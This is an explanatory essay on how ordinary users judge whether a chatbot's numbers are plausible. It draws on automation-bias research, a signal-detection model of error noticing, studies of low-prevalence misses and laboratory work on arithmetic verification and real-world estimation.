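# Lay plausibility checks as a safety layer for AI numerical claims

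## What a plausibility check is and what it is meant to catch

A plausibility check is a person's judgement, from what he or she already knows, of whether a number is about the right size. The person neither recalculates the number nor looks it up. Suppose a hotel guest asks a chatbot how long it takes to walk the 7 km to a lake, and the chatbot answers 14 minutes. She doesn't know the right answer (if she did, she wouldn't have asked). What she does know is that her walk to the station at home is about a kilometre and takes ten or twelve minutes, so seven of those ought to take well over an hour. Or she remembers that people walk at about 5 km/h, and sees that 14 minutes would mean 30 km/h, faster than anyone has ever run that distance. Or she does no sums at all, and 14 minutes just sounds like a stroll round the neighbourhood. Any of these comparisons is enough. None requires the exact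 answer, which is 84 minutes at 5 km/h, and none reveals what went wrong. (Fourteen minutes would be about right for a car in town traffic.)

If the chatbot had answered 70 or 100 minutes, she would have had no reason to object. *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition* (Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra, 2016) treats plausibility as only a tentative judgement that something could be true. It distinguishes this from probability, since two rival explanations can both be highly plausible but not both highly probable. The paper's definition covers only explanations, but the same point applies to numbers. Both 70 and 100 minutes are plausible times for the walk, and at most one is right. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a number is right, though failing it can be strong evidence that it is wrong.

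Ratios measure mistakes of this kind better than differences do. A 70-minute error is much easier to notice on an 84-minute walk than on a week-long train journey. The error factor of a number is how many times too large or too small it is, so 14 minutes instead of 84 is an error factor of six. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. A person's spread is the width of the range she finds plausible for a quantity, measured in powers of ten. The guest might put the walk anywhere between 60 and 110 minutes, a spread of about a quarter of one power of ten. For the weight of an ordinary fair-weather cloud, she might allow anything from a kilogram to a thousand tonnes, a spread of six powers of ten, so hardly any answer could surprise her. A simple formula can relate error factor and spread to the chance that she notices an error. Someone who feels sure that clouds weigh next to nothing would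 reject the correct figure of several hundred tonnes, and doubting a correct number in this way is called a false alarm.

### What the other checks cost

The guest could recalculate the time by dividing 7 km by 5 km/h. This would take her under a minute and expose even a small error, such as an answer of 80 minutes instead of 84. But recalculating can't catch an error in the inputs. If the route is really 9 km long, she would still get 84 minutes, when the correct answer is 108.

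Looking the route up on a map would also expose the false distance, but it takes longer and needs a source that covers the question. No reference work lists how much paint her hallway needs, for example. A chatbot may also have written the web page she finds.

She could also ask a second AI system, which is nearly free and works for almost any question, including the one about the hallway. This exposes mistakes that the two systems don't share, but both may misread an ambiguous question in the same way or have learned the same wrong figure from the same pages. When they disagree, she needs a way to choose between their numbers, which will often be a plausibility check.

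The plausibility check is cruder than these checks, since a wrong number passes if it is about the right size. It can expose a wrong input as well as a wrong calculation, because the reader compares the result with her own experience instead of retracing the chatbot's steps. Its main advantage is that it takes only a second or two and no tools, so she can apply it to every figure in an answer, including those she had no intention of verifying. She is unlikely to look up all twelve numbers in a travel plan, but if one seems implausible, she knows which to look up.

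### Three steps that must all succeed

First the guest has to compare the number with something she knows. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), an account of how people guard against misinformation from one another, Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out that nobody can test a new claim against everything in memory. In their view, trying to understand the claim brings to mind only a very small set of closely related beliefs. The resulting check takes little effort but is imperfect. It fails if she knows how fast people walk but doesn't think of it, or if she has nothing to compare the number with, like a visitor who has always used miles and has no feel for 7 km.

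Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers in everyday problems, helps at this step but isn't enough. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, which describes the tests in a large international survey, lists three mental processes behind numeracy, one of which includes judging whether a solution is reasonable in its context. In one sample task, somebody has used an on-screen calculator to work out how many rolls of wallpaper a room needs, and respondents have to find and correct the value or values entered wrongly. The survey's tasks require no specialised knowledge, but everyday checks often require knowledge of the particular thing being checked. For example, a highly numerate person who has never bought a roof can't tell whether €9,000 is a sensible price for one.

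Next, the guest has to notice the mismatch. She can have both her walking speed and the 14 minutes in mind and still miss it because she is packing a bag or because the answer reads smoothly. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to predict text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. A person who makes up a figure may hesitate over it, but when a chatbot does so, the size of the number may be the only warning.

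The wallpaper task is easier in that respondents know there is an error to find. Researchers can also prompt people by asking whether a given answer is right, and spotting the error then is called prompted detection. The guest has no such cue, so if she notices the 14 minutes while planning her afternoon, that is unprompted detection. Catching errors in ordinary chatbot use depends mostly on this second kind.

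The guest then has to act on the mismatch. Sperber and colleagues distinguish several outcomes when a claim conflicts with what the listener already believes. If the source seems unreliable, the listener rejects the claim. If the source seems authoritative and the old belief is weak, the listener corrects the belief. For example, someone who takes Gil for a man in his early twenties believes him when he says he is 29. If the listener is confident of both the source and the old belief, she has to revise her view of one of them, and choosing which usually takes a conscious decision. These cases concern human speakers, but correcting one's own belief is the outcome to worry about with a chatbot. The guest finds 14 minutes odd, but she concludes that there must be a short cut, or that 7 km is less than she thought, and still leaves an hour too late.

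*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, similarly distinguishes monitoring a system from intervening in it. It adds that intervening requires control as well as understanding. The guest can open a map, but a clerk who doubts a figure can do little about it without the authority to hold up the payment.

The check fails if any one of the three steps fails. For example, teaching people how fast they walk does not help those who notice the error but explain it away.

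### The deliberate route and the automatic one

On the deliberate route, the guest estimates the answer before she reads it ("seven kilometres, a bit over an hour") and then compares the two. For a less familiar quantity, she can build the estimate from pieces, which physicists call Fermi estimation. If her hallway has perhaps 40 square metres of wall, a litre of paint covers about ten, and she wants two coats, she needs about eight litres and should doubt an answer of 80. The order matters because an estimate she makes after reading "80 litres" may lean towards 80. This route takes effort, since she has to decide to check each number, and a user suspicious enough to do that might as well recalculate properly.

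On the automatic route, the user notices an odd number without trying to. *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* (Guigon, Geay and Charpentier, 2026) describes a continuous sense of how likely a claim is to be right, which new information triggers automatically and which stays active during deliberate thought. In their account, this sense depends partly on how credible the source seems. Strictly, a plausibility check considers only the size of the number, but people find it hard to set the source aside. A user who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may find its answer of 14 minutes a little less odd than the same figure from a stranger. The two routes can also work in sequence. Lombardi and colleagues stress that people can explicitly and critically reconsider a plausibility judgement they first made without noticing.

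Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much people check claims automatically. *Belief*, a philosophy paper, defends a "Spinozan" view, on which people automatically believe what they take in and only afterwards reject some of it, often with serious effort. On this view, they often believe a claim without asking whether it fits what they already thought. Sperber and colleagues doubt that trust comes first. They ask how people who examine a claim only when circumstances call for it could recognise those circumstances without already being somewhat vigilant. They compare this vigilance to that of a pedestrian in a crowd, who trusts strangers not to collide with him but still tracks their paths, mostly without being aware of it.

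On the Spinozan view, a tired or distracted guest will tend to keep the 14 minutes, since rejecting the number is the step that takes effort. On the other view, she has a good chance of noticing that it is odd as she works out what the answer means for her afternoon. The two views differ little for numbers that don't matter to her. Sperber and colleagues expect people to spend almost no effort on claims that are irrelevant to them, so on either view she could accept the height of a hill she isn't going to climb even if it were wrong by a factor of ten.

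### Automation bias and overreliance

People accepted bad advice from machines long before chatbots, and research on aviation and healthcare named this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". It takes two forms. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as the guest does if she allows 14 minutes for the walk. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, she might ask the chatbot to check her holiday budget and leave in a hotel bill of €1,200 that should read €120, because the reply raises no problem. Plausibility checks are better suited to commission errors, because the wrong number appears in the chatbot's reply. After an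 omission error, the reply contains nothing odd, so she would have to look at the budget again to find the mistake.

Overreliance is acting on a wrong AI answer, whereas automation bias is a tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing over a decision that one should have kept, and they insist that overreliance refers to behaviour, not a feeling. A guest who plans around the 14 minutes because there is no time to check is overrelying, even if the guest distrusts the figure. Trusting the chatbot completely is not overreliance if its answer happens to be correct.

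The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, as with the weight of the cloud. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and then act on the difference. Someone who doubted every number would never overrely on the chatbot, but would get no use out of it. A count of the incorrect numbers people catch therefore means little without a count of the correct ones they reject.

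### One layer among several

Engineers who design for safety seldom rely on a single barrier. They use several, each with its own gaps, and hope the gaps do not line up. The psychologist James Reason compared this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. A safety layer is one such imperfect barrier. Several layers may catch a wrong figure from a chatbot. The developer trains the model to be accurate, the model may pass arithmetic to a calculator program, other software may screen the output, and then the user reads it. If the user misses the error, a colleague may still notice it, or a signpost may reveal it.

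Gaube and colleagues likewise describe human oversight as a safety layer inside a larger system, since it cannot deal with every risk. They define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation designates people for it and trains them. The hotel guest's plausibility check would not count under this definition, because nobody appointed her and nobody designed or maintains the check. She can make it because she happens to know how fast she walks.

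The value of a lay plausibility check depends on which errors reach users. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong numbers, 20 are off by a factor of ten or more and 80 by less than a factor of two. If users notice 90% of the large errors and none of the small ones, they catch 18. If the developer then adds a calculator that eliminates the large errors, the same users catch nothing, even though they are just as alert. If the calculator instead eliminates the small errors, users catch 18 of the 20 that remain.

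A plausibility check also requires the person's gaps in knowledge to be different from the chatbot's. A person's sense of walking speed comes from her own experience of walking, so a fault in the chatbot can't affect it. But her sense of what a new roof costs may come from an answer the same chatbot gave her last month. If she then checks its next estimate against that figure, she is only comparing the chatbot's answers with each other.

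For many numbers this layer is missing because the reader has no idea what size to expect. AI researchers study the general problem as scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that the human supervisor cannot judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively in training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several approaches, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge learns things they would otherwise miss. Other methods split a hard question into simpler ones that people can supervise. The paint estimate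 is similar but simpler, since someone who has no sense of how many litres of paint a hallway needs may still have a sense of how big a wall is.

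## A simple model of when a wrong number gets noticed

The formula that relates error factor and spread to the hotel guest's chance of noticing an error is only an illustration. Its results come from its assumptions, not from measurements of people checking numbers.

The formula borrows from signal detection theory, whose standard source is a 1966 book by Green and Swets. The theory covers anyone who must decide whether a faint signal is present, such as a radar operator watching a noisy screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Here the signal is an error, and the noise is the guest's uncertainty about the right answer.

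Suppose she has a best guess for some quantity. Guesses like hers scatter around the true value in a bell curve, and s, her spread, is the standard deviation of that curve in powers of ten. About two-thirds of the time her guess lies within one s of the truth. That means within a factor of 1.26 if s is 0.1, a factor of about three if s is 0.5, and a factor of ten if s is 1. The number she reads is off by d powers of ten, where d is the base-10 logarithm of the error factor, so d is 0.3 for a doubling and 1 for a tenfold error. She objects when the number lies more than 2s from her guess in either direction. (The whole range she accepts is therefore 4s wide. Her 60 to 110 minutes for the walk correspond to an s of about 0.07.) Then:

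P(object) = Φ(d/s − 2) + Φ(−d/s − 2)

P(object) is the chance that she objects. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. The ratio d/s is the error in units of her own uncertainty. If the number is too high, the left-hand term is the chance that it seems too high to her. The right-hand term, usually tiny, is the chance that her own guess is so much higher than the number that it seems too low.

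For a correct number, d is zero and the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. This rate is the same at every s, because users who know less also accept a wider range of numbers.

| Number she reads | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15% too high | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice too high | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| Ten times too high | almost 100% | 50% | 16% |
| A hundred times too high | almost 100% | 98% | 50% |

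With an s of 0.1, which she might have for the price of a week's groceries, she catches 84% of doublings but only 9% of 15% errors, not much above her false-alarm rate. With an s of 0.5, she catches only 9% of doublings and half of tenfold errors. With an s of 1, she catches 16% of tenfold errors. She has an even chance of objecting when the error is 2s, which is a factor of 1.6, 10 or 100 for the three columns.

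Signal detection theory calls d/s her sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to LLMs that decide whether to accept or reject recommendations, explains sensitivity as "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer". Her criterion is the threshold she uses, here 2s. This choice is arbitrary, and a more suspicious user would set a lower threshold. She would catch more errors without knowing anything more, and we could tell this only from her higher rate of false alarms.

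### Why a better AI makes doubts less trustworthy

The table gives the chance that she objects to a wrong number. Once she has objected, she would rather know the chance that the number is wrong, which depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about quantities for which s is 0.5, and 5% are wrong, all by a factor of ten, she catches 250 of the 500 errors. She also objects to about 430 of the 9,500 correct answers, so 37% of her objections are justified. If the developer then improves the chatbot until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, she catches 25 of the 50 errors and objects to about 450 correct answers, so only 5% of her objections are justified.

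Her doubts arise because either the chatbot or her own guess is wrong. The chatbot's errors have become ten times rarer while hers are as common as before, so when a number surprises her, it is now more likely that her own guess is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people taking advice from AI, reaches the compatible result that leaning towards acceptance improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person.

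She is still better off with the improved chatbot. Even if she ignores every doubt, 50 errors get past her, compared with 250 when she did her best to catch the old chatbot's errors. But her check now catches at most 25 errors, down from 250.

She could respond by objecting only to larger mismatches. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as signal detection, gives the formula for the best place to draw the line:

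β* = Pr(true) / Pr(error) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "this is wrong" than under "this is right" before objecting pays. The first fraction is the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. The second compares the stakes: the value of leaving a correct answer alone plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the value of catching an error plus the cost of missing one.

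If the stakes are equal, β* is 19 when 5% of answers are wrong and 199 when 0.5% are. Suppose again that s is 0.5 and that all errors are tenfold overestimates. With the old chatbot, she should then object only to numbers more than 17 times her best guess, which catches 32% of the errors. The threshold rises to 67 times her guess with the improved chatbot and catches 5% of the errors, so a perfectly rational user would almost stop checking.

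Unequal stakes can reverse much of this. Suppose catching an error matters twenty times as much as avoiding a false alarm, as when a minute with a map might save her a twenty-minute wait. Her line for doubting the improved chatbot then comes back down to about 12 times her guess, and she catches 44% of the errors. Even a doubt that is right only one time in twenty may be a good reason to look a number up, though it is a poor reason to reject it.

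Knowing the quantity well helps even more. With an s of 0.1, she could limit her objections to numbers more than about three times too high or too low and still catch practically every tenfold error. Fewer than one correct number in a million would set off a false alarm. So the base-rate problem is severe only where her knowledge is vague.

She should also use the error rate for the kind of question she is asking. A chatbot that gets 99.5% of all its numbers right may do much worse on, say, roofing prices in her town. If she bases her trust on a hundred easy answers, she will dismiss doubts she should check.

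### Rare errors and vigilance

So far she has compared every number with her guess with the same care and moved her line only for good reasons. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target in an image, suggests that rarity also changes how people look. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an influential experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

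Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the group had missed 30% (15 of 50) during normal screening. Seven of those 15 were found by all six readers in the later session.

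One setting was a clinic and the other a laboratory, so they differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), as expected, but that difference could be due to chance.

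Rarity seems to change the criterion but not sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there", about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. In the formula, this would mean replacing the 2 with a larger number. If the guest with an s of 0.5 objects at 3s instead of 2s, her false alarms fall from 5% to 0.3%, but she catches 16% of tenfold errors instead of 50%.

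The base-rate argument explains part of that shift. Evans and colleagues call the shift probably adaptive in most circumstances, since it is usually wise to be slow to report something very rare. It does harm in jobs like cancer screening, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs in airport screeners and in drivers looking for road hazards.

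We can be less certain that the effect carries over to chatbot users. All these people were looking for something, whereas the guest is planning her afternoon. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. They cite classification experiments without feedback in which people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets as real ones became rarer. A chatbot user seldom learns whether a particular figure was correct, so this evidence suggests the effect might be weak.

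But feedback may work mainly by teaching people how rare the targets are, and they can learn that in other ways. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students got no feedback after the practice rounds, but the experimenters told them the share of cancerous cells before each block. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies errors when the typical voter is wrong more often than right. A chatbot's reputation for accuracy could likewise lead users to expect few errors and miss them, though the experiment didn't test that.

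How rare a kind of error is may also affect whether users notice it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted items in 92% of cases when the items appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% when the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a user who has learned to look for misplaced decimal points may still miss a rarer error, such as a price in the wrong currency.

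### Misjudged knowledge and skipped comparisons

The formula uses s for two things: how far her guesses really lie from the truth, and how far she thinks they might, which sets her tolerance. People can be wrong about the latter. Suppose her true spread is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.25. She then objects at half the distance and catches 84% of tenfold errors instead of 50%, but she also rejects 32% of correct numbers. If 5% of answers are wrong, only about one objection in eight is justified. The opposite mistake makes her too timid. With a true spread of 0.25 and a believed one of 0.5, she catches half of the tenfold errors, when her knowledge would have let her catch 98%. (Laboratory measurements of people's estimates give some idea of which spreads are realistic.)

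She may feel confident even when something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. In the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the defect and rated their confidence, 34 of the ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants were nearly as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had dealt with it. These ratings concern a finished program rather than knowledge of a quantity, so they don't show whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate their spread.

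A bigger omission is that the formula assumes she always compares the number with something she knows. If she does so for only one number in five, every percentage in the table falls to a fifth of its value. Her chance of noticing a doubling drops from 84% to 17%, and she would miss even a millionfold error four times out of five. That last figure is probably too pessimistic, since an absurd number may attract attention by itself, as on the automatic route.

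Inattention may also explain some of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. But the two explanations are hard to separate by counting mistakes, because a searcher who stops paying attention and answers "nothing there" misses more targets and raises fewer false alarms, which looks partly like a stricter criterion.

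An obvious failure can make people attentive again, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

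### Errors that the user shares

The formula also assumes that her guesses centre on the true value. If she holds a mistaken belief, her chance of objecting depends on how far the chatbot's number is from that belief. For example, if s is 0.5 and she tends to guess ten times too high, she objects to only 5% of numbers with the same tenfold error, but to 50% of correct numbers. A smaller bias can also make her check useless. If she tends to guess about three times too high, she objects to 16% of correct numbers and 16% of tenfold overestimates, so her objections don't help distinguish between them.

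People and LLMs share mistakes, partly because some questions mislead almost everyone, like a reasoning puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave LLMs 3,202 multiple-choice questions that real students had already answered, each with three wrong options. When an LLM got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 50 to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random. The LLMs were older and mostly small, but the mistakes of the larger ones among them were no less like the students'.

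*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent system, GPT-5-mini. The AI was wrong on about 31% of items, and the majority answer of the human participants was right on half of all items. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right on about half of the AI's errors. They were right on fewer than a third of them, or 8.9% of all items. Some of this overlap must come from hard questions. Xu and colleagues also report that people and the AI failed on systematically different types of task, so the overlap is far from complete.

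Most of those questions did not ask for numbers. Forecasting comes closer. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and LLMs were positively correlated, so when one guessed too high, the other tended to as well. Telling the LLM to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

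A second chatbot may not help with such errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small LLMs on order-of-magnitude estimates, and all of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Averaging their answers did not reduce this bias. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between the errors in repeated LLM estimates, where 1 would mean that every estimate missed by the same factor.

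*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled the AI's more closely when they had AI assistance than when they worked alone. The guest who learned the price of a roof from last month's chat is an extreme case, and she may not realise that she is checking the chatbot against its own figure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when they drew on the same information. If she does this, the chatbot's repeated mistake will pass her check and make her more confident in the figure.

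## Laboratory research on number sense and numeracy

The formula gives very different results for a spread of 0.1 and a spread of 1, so it matters which values are realistic. Psychologists have measured how precisely people judge size both in sums, where the answer follows from the numbers on the screen, and in facts about the world, which people have to remember or piece together. People are far more precise with sums, but chatbot users mostly have to judge facts about the world.

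### Rejecting a sum without working it out

Most adults can see that 27 + 16 is not 93 before working out that it is 43, but they probably have to do the sum to reject 45. In an arithmetic verification task, people see a problem with an answer and say whether the answer is true or false. They reject false answers faster and more accurately the further these are from the true one. Psychologists call this the split effect, where the split is the distance between the false answer and the true one.

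The effect appears even when the distances are small. In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, Avancini, Galfano and Szűcs (2014) showed 16 adults multiplications such as 3 × 9, each followed by an answer. The adults took 606 ms to reject answers that were off by 2 and were right 95% of the time, compared with 583 ms and 97% for answers that were off by 4.

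Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems*, used larger distances. They gave 16 students at a Chinese university 180 additions of two-digit numbers, such as 89 + 13, and asked whether each sum was above or below 100. This wasn't strictly verification, because the students never saw a false sum. But they too had to compare a result with a given number, and they didn't always need the exact result.

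| Distance of the sum from 100 | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 | 849 ms | 82.6% |
| 11 or 15 | 652 ms | 97.4% |
| 21 or 25 | 615 ms | 96.9% |

From the first row to the second, the students' response time fell by almost 200 ms and most of their mistakes disappeared. From the second to the third, response time fell by only 37 ms and accuracy did not reliably change. Xiang and colleagues infer that the students added exactly when a sum was near 100 and estimated when it was further away.

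Duverne and Lemaire, in *Age-related differences in arithmetic problem-verification strategies*, explain the split effect in the same way. In their account, people either verify an answer exhaustively, by calculating or remembering the true one, or just judge whether the given answer is plausible. They tested 138 adults aged 20 to 80 on statements such as 271 + 182 < 458. The advantage of large splits shrank with age, especially on harder problems, and slower mental processing accounted for most of the change. If the split effect does come from judging plausibility, older people benefit less from that shortcut.

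The proposed switch between methods is plausible but hard to prove from response times and error rates. A single process that gets steadily easier with distance could produce much the same results, since accuracy can't rise much above 97% and response times can't fall below the time it takes to press a button. Xiang and colleagues also recorded brain activity, which differed between near and middle sums. But it also differed between middle and far sums, where they assume the students used the same method.

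People can also reject an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its size. An even number times any whole number is even, so 6 × 4 can't be 23. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* reports that people usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, although 23 is closer to the correct answer. Other rules do involve size. *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast* gives the example of 225 ÷ 15 = 345, which must be wrong because 345 is more than 225. In *The arithmetic problem size effect in children*, Van Beek, Ghesquièr and colleagues (2014) list both the plausibility check and the odd-or-even check as ways to avoid calculating, so they had the children in their study say the answers aloud.

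The odd-or-even check is little use against a chatbot's mistakes. It works only for exact whole numbers, and it misses any error that changes the result by an even amount. In *Processing of multi-digit additions in high math-anxious individuals*, Núñez-Peña and Suárez-Pellicioni (2015) used false sums that were ten too high, such as 27 + 16 = 53. The last digit is right, so the answer passes the odd-or-even check, and it is only 23% too high. Their 34 psychology students took 767 ms over these sums, compared with 694 ms over correct ones, and got more of them wrong.

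Núñez-Peña and Suárez-Pellicioni had picked half of these students because they were very anxious about maths. The anxious half took 815 ms on average and the others 646 ms. A brain response that normally follows an unexpected answer was also weaker in the anxious students, so the false sums may have seemed more plausible to them. But the anxious students were somewhat worse at arithmetic, which could explain part of the difference.

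If the students in Xiang and colleagues' study had relied only on a sense of size, their 97% accuracy on sums 11 to 15 away from 100 would imply a spread (s) of roughly 0.03, or 7% in either direction. Few chatbot users know real-world quantities that precisely. The students also had every number they needed in front of them and knew they had to judge each sum.

All the verification experiments also measure how well people detect errors when asked to look for them. In Avancini and colleagues' experiment, three-quarters of the answers were false, whereas a chatbot user might see a wrong figure at most one time in twenty.

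Avancini and colleagues also gave the same people a task that required no arithmetic. Two digits, such as 3 and 9, flashed for 60 ms, another number followed, and participants had to say whether it was one of the two digits. They took 678 ms to reject the digits' product (27 for 3 and 9) and 664 ms to reject unrelated numbers close to it, so they seem to have multiplied the digits without meaning to.

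Participants rejected numbers 4 away from the product no faster than numbers 2 away, although their brain activity differed. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing* cites an earlier experiment by Galfano and colleagues in which people were slower when the number was closer to the product. A familiar product can apparently come to mind without people trying to recall it. It is less clear whether larger errors stand out more when people aren't looking for errors, and results for distances of 2 and 4 don't show how people would respond to numbers that are ten times too large.

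### How closely people can estimate real quantities

Someone who reads a population figure for Kenya can't check it by arithmetic alone. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) follow the psychologist Norman Brown's account of how people estimate such figures. People start with a rough idea of the range, say from under a million to over a billion. Then they decide where the country ranks (bigger than most in Africa, much smaller than Nigeria) and pick a number from that part of the range. They can go wrong at either stage. Someone who ranks every country correctly but thinks that a typical one has 100 million inhabitants will still guess far too high.

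Kreis and colleagues ran two experiments, with 286 and 592 German speakers aged 18 to 45. In the second, everyone estimated the populations of 46 countries, typically taking about seven seconds for each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, as the formula does, so guessing half the true value counted as just as wrong as guessing double. They took each person's median error across the countries, and these medians averaged 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A typical guess was therefore off by a factor of about 2.2 or 2.3.

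The median error of 0.35 implies a spread, s, of about 0.52, because half of all guesses in a bell curve lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the middle. This is almost exactly the value in the middle column of the table for the hotel guest. If these people checked population figures as the formula assumes, they would catch about half of tenfold errors and fewer than one in ten doublings.

People differed a great deal, though. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of the median errors was 0.19. Someone one standard deviation better than average has an s of about 0.24 and would catch 99% of tenfold errors, while someone one standard deviation worse has an s of 0.8 and would catch 23%. At the extremes, one participant was typically off by a factor of almost twelve and another was typically within 5% of the truth, though that person may have looked up the answers without admitting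 it.

The formula behind these figures assumes that guesses scatter evenly around the truth and that people know how uncertain they are. Kreis and colleagues did not test these assumptions. They also left out the 19 least accurate participants in the second experiment, so the true average is probably somewhat worse. However, people who can't estimate a figure may still recognise an implausible one. For example, someone who doesn't know Portugal's population might doubt 100 million because they know that Germany has fewer people.

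### What predicts a good estimate

Kreis and colleagues ran the experiments mainly to find out whether general skill with numbers makes people better at estimating. They measured this skill with a number line, a blank line labelled 0 at one end and 1,000 at the other, on which people click where a number such as 486 belongs. The task requires no knowledge of the world, only a sense of how numbers compare. To measure knowledge of the subject, they asked people in the second experiment to rate how often they had engaged with the topic of country populations, on a scale from 1 to 7.

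Both measures predicted accuracy, but subject knowledge was the stronger predictor. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the question about populations were 0.17 standard deviations more accurate. For the number line, the figure was 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second. In the second experiment, a one-standard-deviation advantage in subject knowledge was associated with an error factor about 15% smaller, and the same advantage on the number line with one about 5% smaller.

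Neither effect is large. But Kreis and colleagues acknowledge that a single question about past interest is a crude measure of knowledge. Someone who thinks about populations "very rarely" may still know about them from having lived in six countries. Crude measures tend to understate how much knowledge matters.

Skill at placing numbers on a line was also uncorrelated with how much people had engaged with country populations, so each seems to contribute separately. Kreis and colleagues suggest that number skill may matter less for familiar quantities, such as the sugar in food, than for unfamiliar ones, such as food's carbon footprint. This is a guess, because they tested only populations.

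### Thousands, millions and billions

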